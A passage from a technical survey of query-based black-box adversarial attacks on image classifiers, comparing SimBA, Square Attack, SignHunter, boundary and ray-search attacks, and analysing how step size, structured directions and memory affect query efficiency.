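SimBA therefore has both of the supposed faults, a fixed step size and directions chosen without using earlier query results. It does skip directions it has already tried, but the order in which it tries them doesn't depend on the model's outputs.

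In a test on ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a random pixel direction lowered the correct label's probability 73% of the time. Smooth patterns lowered it 98% of the time, and by more for the same step size. SimBA therefore wastes two queries on about one in four pixel directions, but on only about one in fifty smooth patterns.

With 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries, and SimBA-DCT on 97.8% with 1,283. The bandit attack succeeded on 80.5% with 5,251, and its average distortion was higher. But its query count is suspiciously high. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 993 queries for the bandit attack on a ResNet-50 under an ℓ2 limit, and *Square Attack* later measured 939.

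In that later test, with an ℓ2 limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries, SimBA-DCT averaged only 582 queries per success but failed on 12.7% of images, against 6.8% for the bandit attack. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, SimBA-DCT needs about 2,040 queries per success and the bandit attack about 1,670. SimBA-DCT also does much worse than the bandit attack on Inception v3, but better on VGG-16. Its weakness is that it can't undo a change. Because the directions are perpendicular, T accepted changes add up to a distortion of 0.2√T, which reaches the limit of 5 after 625 changes, so the attack can't succeed after that. SimBA's results are good evidence for choosing smooth directions over pixels, but they do little to show that smooth directions help more than memory.

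### Square Attack: random squares at the limit

Square Attack is stronger evidence. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering the pixel values in each stripe by ε in each colour channel. In each iteration it picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, chosen at random for each colour channel. It then queries the model once and keeps the new square only if the right label's lead over the best wrong label shrinks.

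A preset schedule determines the size of the squares. With the standard ImageNet setting, the first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves that area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and ends with squares of about 3 × 3 pixels.

The attack stores the best image so far, its loss and the current iteration number. It doesn't estimate the gradient or record which squares failed, so it could draw the same losing square twice in a row. It also doesn't favour regions or colours that have worked before. The image itself is a record of earlier queries, because every pixel is shifted by +ε or −ε and the result amounts to a guess at the sign of the gradient for every pixel, assembled from all the squares that were kept. But this record affects only which image the next square modifies.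 The attack draws that square from the same distribution whatever the earlier answers were, so its sampling is memoryless in the sense used here.

*Square Attack* compares it with the bandit attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean number of queries for successful attacks, with the median in brackets.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
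|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | 3.4%, 957 (218) | 1.4%, 727 (136) | 2.0%, 394 (36) |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | 1.0%, 471 (95) | 0.1%, 129 (39) | 0.3%, 95 (43) |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | 0.3%, 197 (24) | 0.0%, 73 (11) | 0.0%, 31 (1) |
| Bandit attack, ℓ2 limit 5 | 9.8%, 1,486 (660) | 6.8%, 939 (392) | 10.2%, 511 (196) |
| SimBA-DCT, ℓ2 limit 5 | 35.5%, 651 (564) | 12.7%, 582 (467) | 7.9%, 452 (360) |
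| Square Attack, ℓ2 limit 5 | 7.1%, 1,100 (385) | 0.7%, 616 (170) | 0.8%, 377 (109) |

Under the ℓ∞ limit, the bandit attack needs five to thirteen times as many queries on average, and it still fails more often. The comparison doesn't put it at a disadvantage, because its results here are better than in the original paper. Fixing a bug in how its published code selected test images lowered its query count on Inception v3 from 1,117 to 957.

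The ℓ2 version of Square Attack has a smaller lead, and it has to remove distortion from one part of the image before it can add some elsewhere. In targeted ℓ2 attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 60,000 queries, it failed on 33.5% of 200 images, while the bandit attack failed on 24.5% with a similar mean query count. Square Attack also did worse than Bayesian optimization, which stores the result of every query, in the 1,000-query tests on Inception v3 by Cheng, Miao and colleagues. Simple random search has therefore beaten one prominent kind of memory-based attack by a wide margin, but not every kind in every setting.

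Square Attack has an advantage on models whose gradients are misleading. Some defences flatten the loss around each image, so a stored gradient holds little information. Square Attack doesn't need the slope, because it only compares the losses at two points some distance apart. On a digit classifier hardened against ℓ∞ changes but attacked under an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, the bandit attack left 32.4% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack left 2.4%.

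### Changing only the directions

*Square Attack* reports an ablation that varies only the changes the attack tries, and keeps the acceptance rule, the schedule and the lack of memory the same. This comes closer to isolating the effect of those changes than a comparison between two complete attacks, which can't show which part made the difference. The ablation uses ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and every version succeeded on all images.

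| Pixels changed in each query | Signs | Starting image | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Separate for every pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | Separate for every pixel | Random noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| A square | Separate for every pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| A rectangle | One per colour channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
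| A square | One per colour channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| A square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Changing squares of constant sign instead of scattered pixels with separate signs cuts the mean number of queries from 401 to 73, a factor of 5.5. This change involves no memory, and it is the best single piece of evidence that directions matter.

However, even the worst versions in the table beat the bandit attack's mean of 727 queries on the same model, although they lack its memory and spatial structure. They take long steps, starting at the distortion limit and staying there, while the bandit attack starts at the clean photograph and works outwards. Part of Square Attack's lead is therefore better explained by step length than by direction.

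### Why structured directions help

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which is also the assumption behind the bandit attack's data prior. An attacker who changes whole tiles instead of single pixels searches a much smaller space. Suppose the tiles, or smooth waves, span D dimensions, and a share ρ of the gradient's squared length lies in that space. The attacker's q random directions capture q/D of that share on average, so

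expected squared cosine = ρ · q/D,

compared with q/d for directions from the full space. The restriction pays whenever ρ is greater than D/d.

Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels reduce a 224 × 224 colour image from 150,528 dimensions to 2,352, which is 64 times fewer. Even if these tiles capture only a tenth of the gradient's squared length, the squared cosine is 6.4 times larger for the same number of queries. Perfect memory gave a gain of about five times in the earlier calculation, where successive gradients had a cosine of 0.9. The two methods can be combined, but tiling gives its full benefit from the first query, while the benefit of memory has to build up.

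*QEBA* (2020), a label-only attack, uses low-frequency waves for the same purpose. It keeps the lowest 1/r of the frequencies along each axis of the image, so r = 4 leaves about a sixteenth of the patterns. It justifies this by claiming that the low frequencies contain most of the gradient information. If that is right, ρ is above one half and the gain at r = 4 is more than eightfold.

Constant signs help for a related reason. If the gradient is equal at every pixel of an h × h block, changing all the pixels with the same sign adds h² equal contributions. With independent signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum is typically about h times a single contribution. For the first squares on a 224 × 224 image, the constant-sign sum is about 50 times larger. Real gradients are far less regular, and constant signs only halved the mean number of queries in the ablation.

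*Square Attack* also gives a reason to prefer squares to other shapes. The first layer of most image classifiers slides small filters across the picture, and a filter reacts most strongly when the change covers it completely. If the change is limited to 100 pixels, a 10 × 10 square covers a 3 × 3 filter in 64 positions, a 5 × 20 rectangle in 54, and a 2 × 50 strip in none. This argument concerns only the first layer and the largest possible reaction, so it is a plausible reason to choose squares but does not explain the results.

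### Searching over signs

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best small step depends only on the sign of each gradient entry, so an attacker can ignore the entries' sizes. SignHunter, which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly introduced in 2020, starts with one guess for all signs and flips them in blocks, first the whole image, then halves, then quarters. It keeps each flip that raises the loss. The early flips affect thousands of pixels at once, and later ones correct smaller strips.

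The coarse start helps at small budgets. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) ran several attacks on 19 ImageNet classifiers, most of them hardened, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. After 100 iterations, SignHunter was ahead of Square Attack on all 19. On the standard ResNet-50, the model misclassified 50.1% of images under SignHunter and 47.6% under Square Attack, including those it already got wrong before the attack. After 1,000 iterations, the figures were 80.8% for SignHunter and 84.6% for Square Attack. SignHunter may have fallen behind because it tries each block once in a fixed layout, so it can't return to a promising region with a square in a different position.

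RayS, by Chen and Gu (2020), applies the same block-flipping to label-only attacks, using distances to the boundary in place of losses. It first queries a new direction at the best distance found so far. If the label doesn't change there, the direction is worse, and RayS rejects it after that one query. If the label does change, RayS runs a binary search for the new distance. It stores only one direction and one distance, yet it was the strongest label-only baseline in the *ADBA* tests.

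### Moving instead of estimating

In SurFree (2020), Maho, Furon and Le Merrer raised a more general objection to gradient estimation in label-only attacks. The distortion doesn't fall while an attack like HopSkipJumpAttack collects probes for its estimate, and a budget of 1,000 queries leaves room for few such pauses.

SurFree uses its queries to test moves. It takes the line from the original photograph to the current boundary image, picks a random low-frequency direction perpendicular to that line, and works in the plane they span. If the boundary is flat, the closest boundary point in that plane lies on the circle whose diameter is the segment between the two images. The attack moves along this circle by an angle θ, which multiplies the distortion by cos θ, and uses a binary search to find the largest θ at which the model still misclassifies the image. The SurFree paper reports that distortion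 falls faster over the first few hundred to a thousand queries, and that results stay competitive with gradient-estimating attacks at larger budgets.

SurFree works only with good directions. Suppose the boundary is flat and the line to the original image has a cosine of 0.1 with the boundary's normal. A random direction from all 150,528 dimensions typically reduces the distortion by about 0.03%. If the attacker instead draws from 2,352 smooth patterns whose combinations can reproduce the normal exactly, the reduction is about 2%. Without subspace sampling, SurFree would be about as slow as the original Boundary Attack.

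Brunner and colleagues measured the effect of directions in the Boundary Attack itself. Their Biased Boundary Attack can prefer three kinds of direction:

- Smooth noise, from a generator of natural-looking textures called Perlin noise.
- Masked noise, which is stronger where the current image and the original still differ. The attacker has to remove those differences eventually, whereas any change to pixels that already match would need undoing.
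- Noise that leans towards the gradient of a surrogate model.

Every row of the next table uses the same step rule, and none of the direction preferences uses past query results except through the current image. The table gives success rates for targeted attacks on Inception v3 with 1,000 photographs.

| Preferred directions | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 17% | 33% |
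| Surrogate gradient | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| Mask | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| Smooth noise | 8% | 31% | 57% |
| Smooth noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 80% |
| All three | 10% | 48% | 85% |

Smooth noise and the mask together raised the success rate from 33% to 80%, more than the sum of their separate gains. Like the Square Attack ablation, this is evidence that changing the directions alone can produce a large gain, in this case for label-only attacks.

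How evenly the attacker spreads random directions matters less. Wang, Lin and Wang (2022), in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Based on Latin Hypercube Sampling*, replaced HopSkipJumpAttack's independent probes with a set that covers the range of every pixel value evenly. On ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images, their attack's mean distortion was 18% lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's at 1,000 queries but only 3% lower at 20,000. Their attack also increases the number of probes per step more slowly, which could explain some of the gain. Random directions in 150,528 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, so there is little unevenness to remove.

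### Directions from another model

A surrogate model can supply a direction that fits the particular image. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine α with the target's, and the attacker measures the slope along it and along q − 1 random directions perpendicular to it, the expected squared cosine is

α² + (1 − α²)(q − 1)/(d − 1).

With α = 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees) and q = 20, this is about 0.0101 on a 224 × 224 image, compared with 0.00013 for twenty random directions. One measurement along even this mediocre surrogate gradient contributes about as much as 1,500 random ones. The transfer-based prior of Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) builds on this idea in score-based attacks.

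Prior-OPT (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for label-only attacks that search for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary. In SQBA, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) use a pretrained surrogate to guide a label-only search. They report about five times the success rate of the attacks they compared it with at budgets of 100 and 250 queries, which are too small to build up much history.

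The gain depends entirely on α. The surrogate tested by Brunner and colleagues was weak, and adversarial images made directly on it fooled the target only 9% of the time. Adding its gradient to the other two preferences raised success only from 80% to 85%, and at 10,000 queries the version with the surrogate was slightly behind, at 69% against 72%. They argue that a bad surrogate only slows their attack, because most of each step remains random, whereas an attack that relies on transfer alone can fail completely. The query count also leaves out the effort of training the surrogate, which *Square Attack* describes as particularly high for ImageNet.

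### Better starting points

The starting image determines how far the attack has to go. In *Copy and Paste* (2019), Brunner, Diehl and Knoll started targeted attacks by pasting small patches from images of the target class into the original photograph, instead of using a whole image of that class. They report that this reduced the queries for a Boundary Attack by 81%. Most of the photograph is unchanged at the start, so the attack only has to reduce the patches' effect.

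Square Attack's stripes are another example. Starting from stripes instead of random noise lowered the median on ResNet-50 from 26 queries to 11. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the model for at least half of the photographs, and no step-size rule or memory can improve on that. Under the ℓ2 limit the starting pattern hardly mattered, with means between 616 and 696 queries for all the patterns tried.

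### What a restricted search leaves out

The formula ρ · q/D also shows the drawback of a smaller space. The squared cosine can't exceed ρ, however many directions the attacker measures, because the rest of the gradient lies outside that space. If the best adversarial change is outside it too, the attack will never find it.

In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT, which searches only smooth patterns, needed a median of 4,854 queries, against 7,038 for plain SimBA, which can change any pixel. But SimBA-DCT still had not succeeded on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while plain SimBA succeeded on all the images. Restricting the search to smooth patterns also helps less when there are fewer dimensions to remove. On the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10, SimBA-DCT averaged 353 queries and plain SimBA averaged 322.

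Smooth directions are not always the right ones either. Stripes one pixel wide fool VGG-16 in one query, though they vary from left to right about as sharply as an image can. An attack restricted to low frequencies couldn't represent them. Large squares can also fail. If the gradient alternated in sign like a chessboard, the slope along every square with an even side and a constant sign would be exactly zero. This is why the convergence proof in *Square Attack* covers the version with a separate sign for each pixel and not the faster version that the attack uses.

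Most attacks deal with this by starting coarse and refining later. SimBA-DCT adds higher frequencies once it has tried the low ones, SignHunter halves its blocks, and Square Attack shrinks its squares. These attacks need a rule for when to refine.

### The schedule as a step-size rule

Square Attack's schedule for the size of its squares also sets the step size. Every changed pixel moves by the same amount, so the ℓ2 distance the image moves depends only on the square's area. Over a full run, the square's side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3, which makes the update step about sixteen times shorter. A leading example of the case for directions therefore depends on a shrinking step, although the schedule is preset and does not adjust to the model's outputs.

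On an ordinary ResNet-50, the initial size hardly matters, as the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries at every size tried between 1.25% and 40% of the image. It matters more for hardened models and small query budgets. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that researchers had designed two schedules by hand, and that the original one is scaled to fit the query budget. The attacker therefore has to know in advance when they will stop.

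Yatsura and colleagues replaced the schedule with a small neural network that takes the current query number and a running average of how often recent squares succeeded, and returns the size of the next square. It keeps the squares large for longer when many succeed and shrinks them sooner when few do. This resembles the one-fifth rule, except that training sets the details. A second network chooses colours based partly on how often each has worked recently. Positions are still uniformly random. They trained both networks on a single hardened CIFAR-10 classifier to which they had full access, then used them to attack other models through queries alone.

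The controller's gains shrink as the query budget grows. The table shows how much further the controller reduced accuracy than the better of the two manual schedules across 16 hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Query budget | Mean improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.3 points | 3.1 to 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.6 points | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | −0.1 to 1.0 |

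On undefended ImageNet models, the differences can be much larger. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 2,500 queries, the original schedule left 62.5% of images correctly classified and not moved to the target class, compared with 27.8% for the controller. In untargeted attacks with 500 queries, the figures were 8.8% and 2.9%. But on Inception v3, the controller was slightly worse than the original schedule in untargeted attacks with 2,500 or 5,000 queries.

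An ablation on one hardened CIFAR-10 model measured the effect of each network. With a budget of 500 queries, the size network lowered the remaining accuracy from 80.0% under the better manual schedule to 76.9%, and adding the colour network changed nothing. At 2,500 queries, the size network lowered accuracy by a point, and the colour network lowered it by another 0.8. Feedback about success rates therefore helped more here than a memory of which colours had worked, though a memory of colours alone is very limited.

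### Square Attack in 2025 and 2026

Square Attack is still a standard baseline and is part of AutoAttack, a widely used suite for testing robustness. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) tested it on 100 selected images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It succeeded on every image, averaging 887, 471 and 2,209 iterations respectively, with one new candidate per iteration. On MNIST, the paper's own general-purpose method needed 1,247 iterations with ten candidates each, or about 12,500 evaluations, but its changes were half as large in ℓ2 norm. Square Attack always uses the full distortion it is allowed, so it suits an attacker with a fixed limit better than one who wants the smallest change.

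Other shapes can work better than squares. Oe and colleagues replace the squares with superpixels, compact groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. After 1,000 iterations, their method's success rate averaged 2.1 points higher than that of the best earlier attack on each model. The method also uses a different search procedure, so the shapes may not account for all of the gain. Several of the hardened models in the test were vision transformers, which rely much less on sliding filters than convolutional networks do. After 100 iterations, Square Attack trailed the best earlier attack on these transformers by 1.1 to 1.7 points, about the same gap as on the hardened convolutional networks.

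*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports the opposite experiment, which kept the random squares but replaced the simple acceptance rule with a search that maintains ten candidate solutions and draws them towards a consensus. The more elaborate search did not improve on Square Attack. On Inception v3, it averaged 227 queries with 1.2% failures, compared with 197 queries and 0.3% for Square Attack. Its mean query counts on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were also higher than those originally published for Square Attack.

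*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* runs Square Attack on the compressed representation inside an image generator instead of on pixels, with the initial square size still set to 5%. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) calls Square Attack very powerful and query-efficient, and proposes a defense that multiplies the model's scores by a random factor for each query. Square Attack decides whether to keep each square by comparing two losses, so the random factor can make it keep bad squares and reject good ones.

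## Whether memory still helps when the step size is right

A 2021 convergence analysis by Cheng and colleagues suggests that the savings from adapting the step size and from remembering earlier answers largely overlap, because one common kind of memory works mainly by making up for steps that are too short. The analysis covers History-PRGF, a method Meier and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adds its previous gradient estimate to q fresh random directions.

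### One remembered direction among fresh ones

Let D be the squared cosine between the stored direction and the current gradient. The stored direction captures a share D of the gradient's squared length, and q random directions perpendicular to it capture q/(d − 1) of the rest on average. The result has the same form as the earlier formula for a surrogate's gradient:

expected squared cosine = D + q(1 − D)/(d − 1).

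By this formula, even a very poor memory helps. On a 224 × 224 colour image, 20 fresh directions capture about 0.00013 of the gradient. A stored direction at 88.2 degrees to the gradient has D = 0.001, so adding it multiplies the total by about 8.5. A useless stored direction wastes only one query out of 22.

### What a step does to the stored direction

How large D can be depends on how far the attack has just moved. Suppose the loss rises with slope s along the estimated direction v, and the gradient changes at a rate of at most L. Moving a distance η along v then raises the loss by at least

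ηs − Lη²/2.

This guaranteed gain is largest at η = s/L, which is what "best step" means here. A step that is a fraction r of the best one has 2r − r² of the maximum guaranteed gain, so half the best step has 75% of it and a tenth has 19%.

The same reasoning limits how quickly the stored direction goes out of date. Over a move of length rs/L, the gradient can change by at most rs, so the slope along v is still at least (1 − r)s afterwards. The gradient may also have become longer, which would reduce the cosine, but Cheng and colleagues prove that the cosine is still at least 1 − r times its old value. If C is the squared cosine of the previous estimate, then

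D ≥ (1 − r)² · C.

At r = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so the bound does not guarantee that memory helps. The best step may have taken the attack to the highest point it can reach along v, in which case the old direction gives no further progress.

That is the worst case, because L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes anywhere. In most places the gradient changes more slowly, so the step s/L stops short of the highest point along v. Some slope remains in that direction, so the stored direction is still useful.

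### A step ten times too short

If r = 0.1 and the bound holds with equality, the old cosine shrinks by a tenth with each step, as in the earlier calculation with a gradient correlation of 0.9. The squared cosine therefore settles at the same value, (q/d)/0.19, which is about 5.3 times what the fresh directions give alone. Progress per iteration is proportional to the squared cosine times 2r − r², so the short step makes 19% of the best progress without memory. Memory multiplies that by 5.3, bringing it to almost exactly 100%.

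The two factors nearly cancel for other step sizes too. A short step multiplies progress by 1 − (1 − r)², and memory divides it by nearly the same number. The table applies the formulas to a 224 × 224 picture with 20 fresh directions. The last column gives the number of queries needed for the squared cosine to reach 90% of its final value, at 22 queries per iteration.

| Step relative to the best | Progress without memory | Gain in squared cosine from memory | Progress with memory | Queries to build up the memory |
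|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none guaranteed | 100% | – |
| 1/2 | 75% | 1.3 times | 100% | about 40 |
| 1/10 | 19% | 5.3 times | 99.9% | about 240 |
| 1/100 | 2% | 50 times | 99% | about 2,500 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.2% | 470 times | 94% | about 24,000 |

Memory can therefore compensate for a step that is ten times too short within a few hundred queries. If the step is a thousand times too short, most attacks would run out of queries before the memory had built up.

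### Line search as the competing remedy

An attacker can also correct the step directly with a line search, which tries several lengths along the chosen direction and keeps the best. If the step is a thousand times too short, doubling it repeatedly brings it to about the right length in ten queries, and later iterations need only small corrections. The one-fifth rule similarly adjusts the step in random search, without any extra queries. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that, under weak assumptions, a line search would give the memoryless method the same guarantee it has at the best step.

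A perfect line search would also make History-PRGF's memory useless. At the highest point along a line, the slope along that line is zero, so the new gradient is perpendicular to the last move. D is then zero, and the query along the stored direction adds nothing to the gradient estimate.

In practice, line searches stop near the highest point rather than on it, so a little slope usually remains. Memory also avoids the extra waiting of a line search, because the attacker can send the additional query together with the fresh ones. This result applies only to a memory that stores the last direction moved. Success rates by coordinate, or a full record of past answers, could still help an attacker whose step sizes are exactly right.

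### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The formulas for D and the squared cosine require only a smooth loss and exact slopes. The theorems about the whole run also assume that the problem is convex, which isn't true of attacks on neural networks. They cover steps in the range

q/(d − 1) ≤ r ≤ 1.

With 20 directions, the shortest step allowed is about 1/7,500 of the best step on a 224 × 224 image, and 1/39 on a 784-pixel digit. Below that range, memory can't make up for the short step, because even a perfect gradient estimate makes very little progress with steps that small.

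The main theorem for smooth convex functions applies only after d/q iterations. On the larger picture, that is about 7,500 iterations, or more than 150,000 queries, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a typical attack with a budget of 10,000. With 20 directions, its error bound is also at least 3.6 times as large as the bound for a memoryless search at the best step. However, Cheng and colleagues describe the constants as loose, and the calculation above suggests that memory takes effect much sooner than d/q iterations.

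They also tested the method on artificial functions with 500 dimensions. At the best step size, memory did no harm. When they cut the step to a fiftieth of that size, memoryless search slowed down badly, while History-PRGF still performed at least comparably to memoryless search at the best step. On one function that was strongly curved near its minimum and flatter further out, memory helped even at the nominally best step. That step was chosen to suit the strong curvature near the minimum, so it was too short for the flatter region where the search began. Even the best fixed step can therefore be wrong for most of a run, and memory can help in that case.

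### The test on 500 digits

Cheng and colleagues then ran targeted score-based attacks on 500 MNIST digits, with an ℓ2 limit of about 3.5 and 20 fresh directions per iteration. The step size here multiplies the gradient estimate, so the moves get shorter when the slope is small. The table gives the median number of queries.

| Step | Without memory | History-PRGF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 777 | 484 |
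| 0.1 | 1,596 | 572 |
| 0.05 | not reported | 704 |

As the theory predicts, memory helped more when the step size was worse, saving 38% of the queries at the longer step and 64% at the shorter one. Halving the step doubled the number of queries without memory, but even cutting it to a quarter raised the number by only 45% with memory. These counts exclude the one query per iteration that checks whether the attack has succeeded, which would add only about 5% to each count.

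No memoryless run used a step longer than 0.2, so the most useful comparison is missing. Near the best step length, halving the step should require only about a third more iterations. Here, halving the step doubled the number of iterations, which suggests that 0.2 was still well short of the best length.

The theory allows a rough estimate of how many queries the missing run, a memoryless attack at the best step size, would have needed. The median query counts are exact multiples of 21 without memory and 22 with it, which gives 37 and 76 iterations without memory and 22 and 26 with it. Fitting the formulas to the two ratios puts the step of 0.2 at about 36% of the best step and the step of 0.1 at about 18%. These estimates agree well, since the second step is half the first. At the best step, the memoryless attack would then have needed about 22 to 25 iterations, or 450 to 520 queries, about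 the same as the 484 with memory.

This estimate applies a worst-case bound to a real network as if it were an exact formula, so it could easily be wrong. It implies that memory should have made all three steps equally fast, but the query count rose from 484 to 704 as the step shrank. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the loss function, which isn't smooth. Still, the results fit the view that memory was mostly making up for a short step. They are good evidence that memory makes an attack less sensitive to a badly chosen step, but not that memory improves on a well-chosen step.

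### Accelerated random search

In ordinary optimization, memory can help even at the best step size. With exact gradients and a smooth convex function, the standard bound on the error of plain gradient descent after T iterations is proportional to 1/T. Nesterov's accelerated method, which also uses the results of earlier steps, has a bound proportional to 1/T². In 2017, Nesterov and Spokoiny extended the method to gradients estimated from function values and called the result accelerated random search.

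The search keeps two points, the current input x and a second point m that accumulates past gradient estimates. In each iteration it estimates the gradient at a look-ahead point between them,

y = (1 − α)x + αm,

and uses the result to move both. The new x is a cautious step from y. The update to m uses an estimate that is correct on average. Because q random directions capture only q/d of the gradient on average, the search multiplies the measured part by d/q. This makes single estimates very noisy, but the random errors partly cancel as m adds them up, whereas a systematic error would not.

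In the attacks on MNIST digits, acceleration made little difference. With a step size of 0.2, the accelerated method needed a median of 735 queries, 5% fewer than the plain method. With a step size of 0.1, it needed 1,386, which was 13% fewer. When Cheng and colleagues combined acceleration with the stored direction, the medians for the three step sizes were 484, 550 and 726, almost the same as for History-PRGF. They call the accelerated and plain methods comparable, and suggest that the attacks ended too soon for acceleration to show an advantage, or that acceleration may not speed up non-convex problems.

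The formulas support the first explanation. With the settings used in that study, α starts at about q/d, or 1/39 for these digits. The look-ahead point therefore starts almost identical to x, and momentum needs about 39 iterations to have much effect. The accelerated attacks typically ended after 35 iterations at the longer step and 66 at the shorter one, and the gain was larger in the longer runs. On a 224 × 224 picture, momentum would need about 7,500 iterations to have much effect. Over a budget of 10,000 queries, the bound on the error would fall by only about 6%.

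### Turning labels into a smooth objective

Accelerated search needs a quantity that changes gradually, but labels change abruptly. Ray search obtains a gradual quantity by searching over directions instead of images. For a direction θ from the original photograph, let g(θ) be the distance to the first point along that ray where the attack succeeds. A small change in θ usually changes g(θ) only slightly, so the attacker can estimate the gradient of g and turn the ray towards closer parts of the decision boundary.

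OPT, the first attack of this kind, uses many queries because it finds each distance by binary search and estimates slopes from the differences. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), which introduces the Prior-OPT attack, notes that determining g accurately from labels alone takes many queries.

Sign-OPT replaces most of the binary searches with single queries. Like RayS, it tests a new direction with one query at the current distance g(θ), but the new direction is only a small turn towards u. If the attack succeeds there, the turn is an improvement, and otherwise it makes things worse. Sign-OPT then adds up all the tested turns, each with a plus or minus sign depending on its result.

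The signs don't show how much each turn helps, so the estimate is less accurate. Its expected squared cosine is

(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1),

which for large q is about 64% of the q/d that exact slopes would give. But each slope in OPT requires a whole binary search. If that takes ten queries, Sign-OPT captures about six times as much of the gradient per query.

### ARS-OPT and its rivals

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, applied accelerated search to this objective. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a current direction θ and a momentum vector m, both of which start at the same initial direction. Each iteration has three steps:

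1. Form the look-ahead direction θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm.
2. Build a direction v at θ̃ from Sign-OPT's single-query tests, then measure the slope of g along v. The slope times v is the first gradient estimate, e₁. Multiplying it by d/(2(q − 1)/π + 1) gives the second, e₂, which is correct on average.
3. Set θ to θ̃ − e₁/L, and subtract a multiple of e₂ from m.

A variant called PARS-OPT also measures the slope of g along gradients from surrogate models.

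Xu and colleagues compared the attacks with 13 others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Sign-OPT is the closest match to plain ARS-OPT, because both build v the same way. The table gives their mean ℓ2 distortion (lower is better) on two older classifiers.

| Classifier and goal | Attack | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 23.27 | 8.79 | – |
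| | ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 | – |
| Inception-v4, targeted | Sign-OPT | 65.20 | 48.33 | 27.53 | 16.28 |
| | ARS-OPT | 65.53 | 46.60 | 24.02 | 12.69 |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted | Sign-OPT | 53.40 | 26.41 | 9.90 | – |
| | ARS-OPT | 41.91 | 20.04 | 7.21 | – |
| Swin Transformer, targeted | Sign-OPT | 44.91 | 35.98 | 25.27 | 19.95 |
| | ARS-OPT | 38.85 | 26.14 | 12.99 | 6.96 |

ARS-OPT was slightly behind Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 from 4,000 queries onward. It was clearly ahead on the Swin Transformer, where its distortion in targeted attacks was about a third of Sign-OPT's after 20,000 queries. In untargeted attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% of images within 10,000 queries, compared with 19.4% for Sign-OPT.

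The claim to beat all 13 rivals depends on the variants that use surrogates or a smaller search space. PARS-OPT with two surrogates had the lowest distortion at every budget in the untargeted attacks on both classifiers. A version of ARS-OPT that draws its random directions from a smaller space had the lowest distortion in targeted attacks at 20,000 queries. But QEBA, the 2020 attack that also searches a smaller space, beat that version at every budget in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4.

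### How much of the gain is momentum

Switching from Sign-OPT to ARS-OPT adds momentum and replaces the step rule at the same time, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of momentum. Xu and colleagues note that earlier ray-search attacks typically choose their step by line search, whereas ARS-OPT multiplies its gradient estimate by a fixed number and caps the estimate's length. A fair test would run ARS-OPT with α set to zero and everything else unchanged.

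PARS-OPT and Prior-OPT are also closely matched, since they use the same procedure for their first gradient estimate. With two surrogates each, PARS-OPT had 26% less distortion than Prior-OPT after 2,000 queries in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, but only 2% less after 10,000. In targeted attacks, its distortion was slightly higher after 2,000 queries and 31% lower after 20,000. Here too, the attacks may differ in their step rules.

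The paper's ablation section doesn't settle the matter either. Its plots show theoretical calculations, such as how the convergence bound improves with a better surrogate. None compares attacks with and without momentum.

Momentum may also have done little in the basic version. If ARS-OPT starts with Cheng and colleagues' setting for accelerated random search, α begins at a few ten-thousandths for typical numbers of directions. The current direction and the momentum vector then stay almost identical for roughly the first 1.6d queries, or about 420,000 on a 299 × 299 picture. In a run of 20,000 queries, the attack would behave almost like plain descent with a fixed step, and its lead over Sign-OPT would have to come mainly from the step rule. A different starting value for α could make momentum take effect much sooner.

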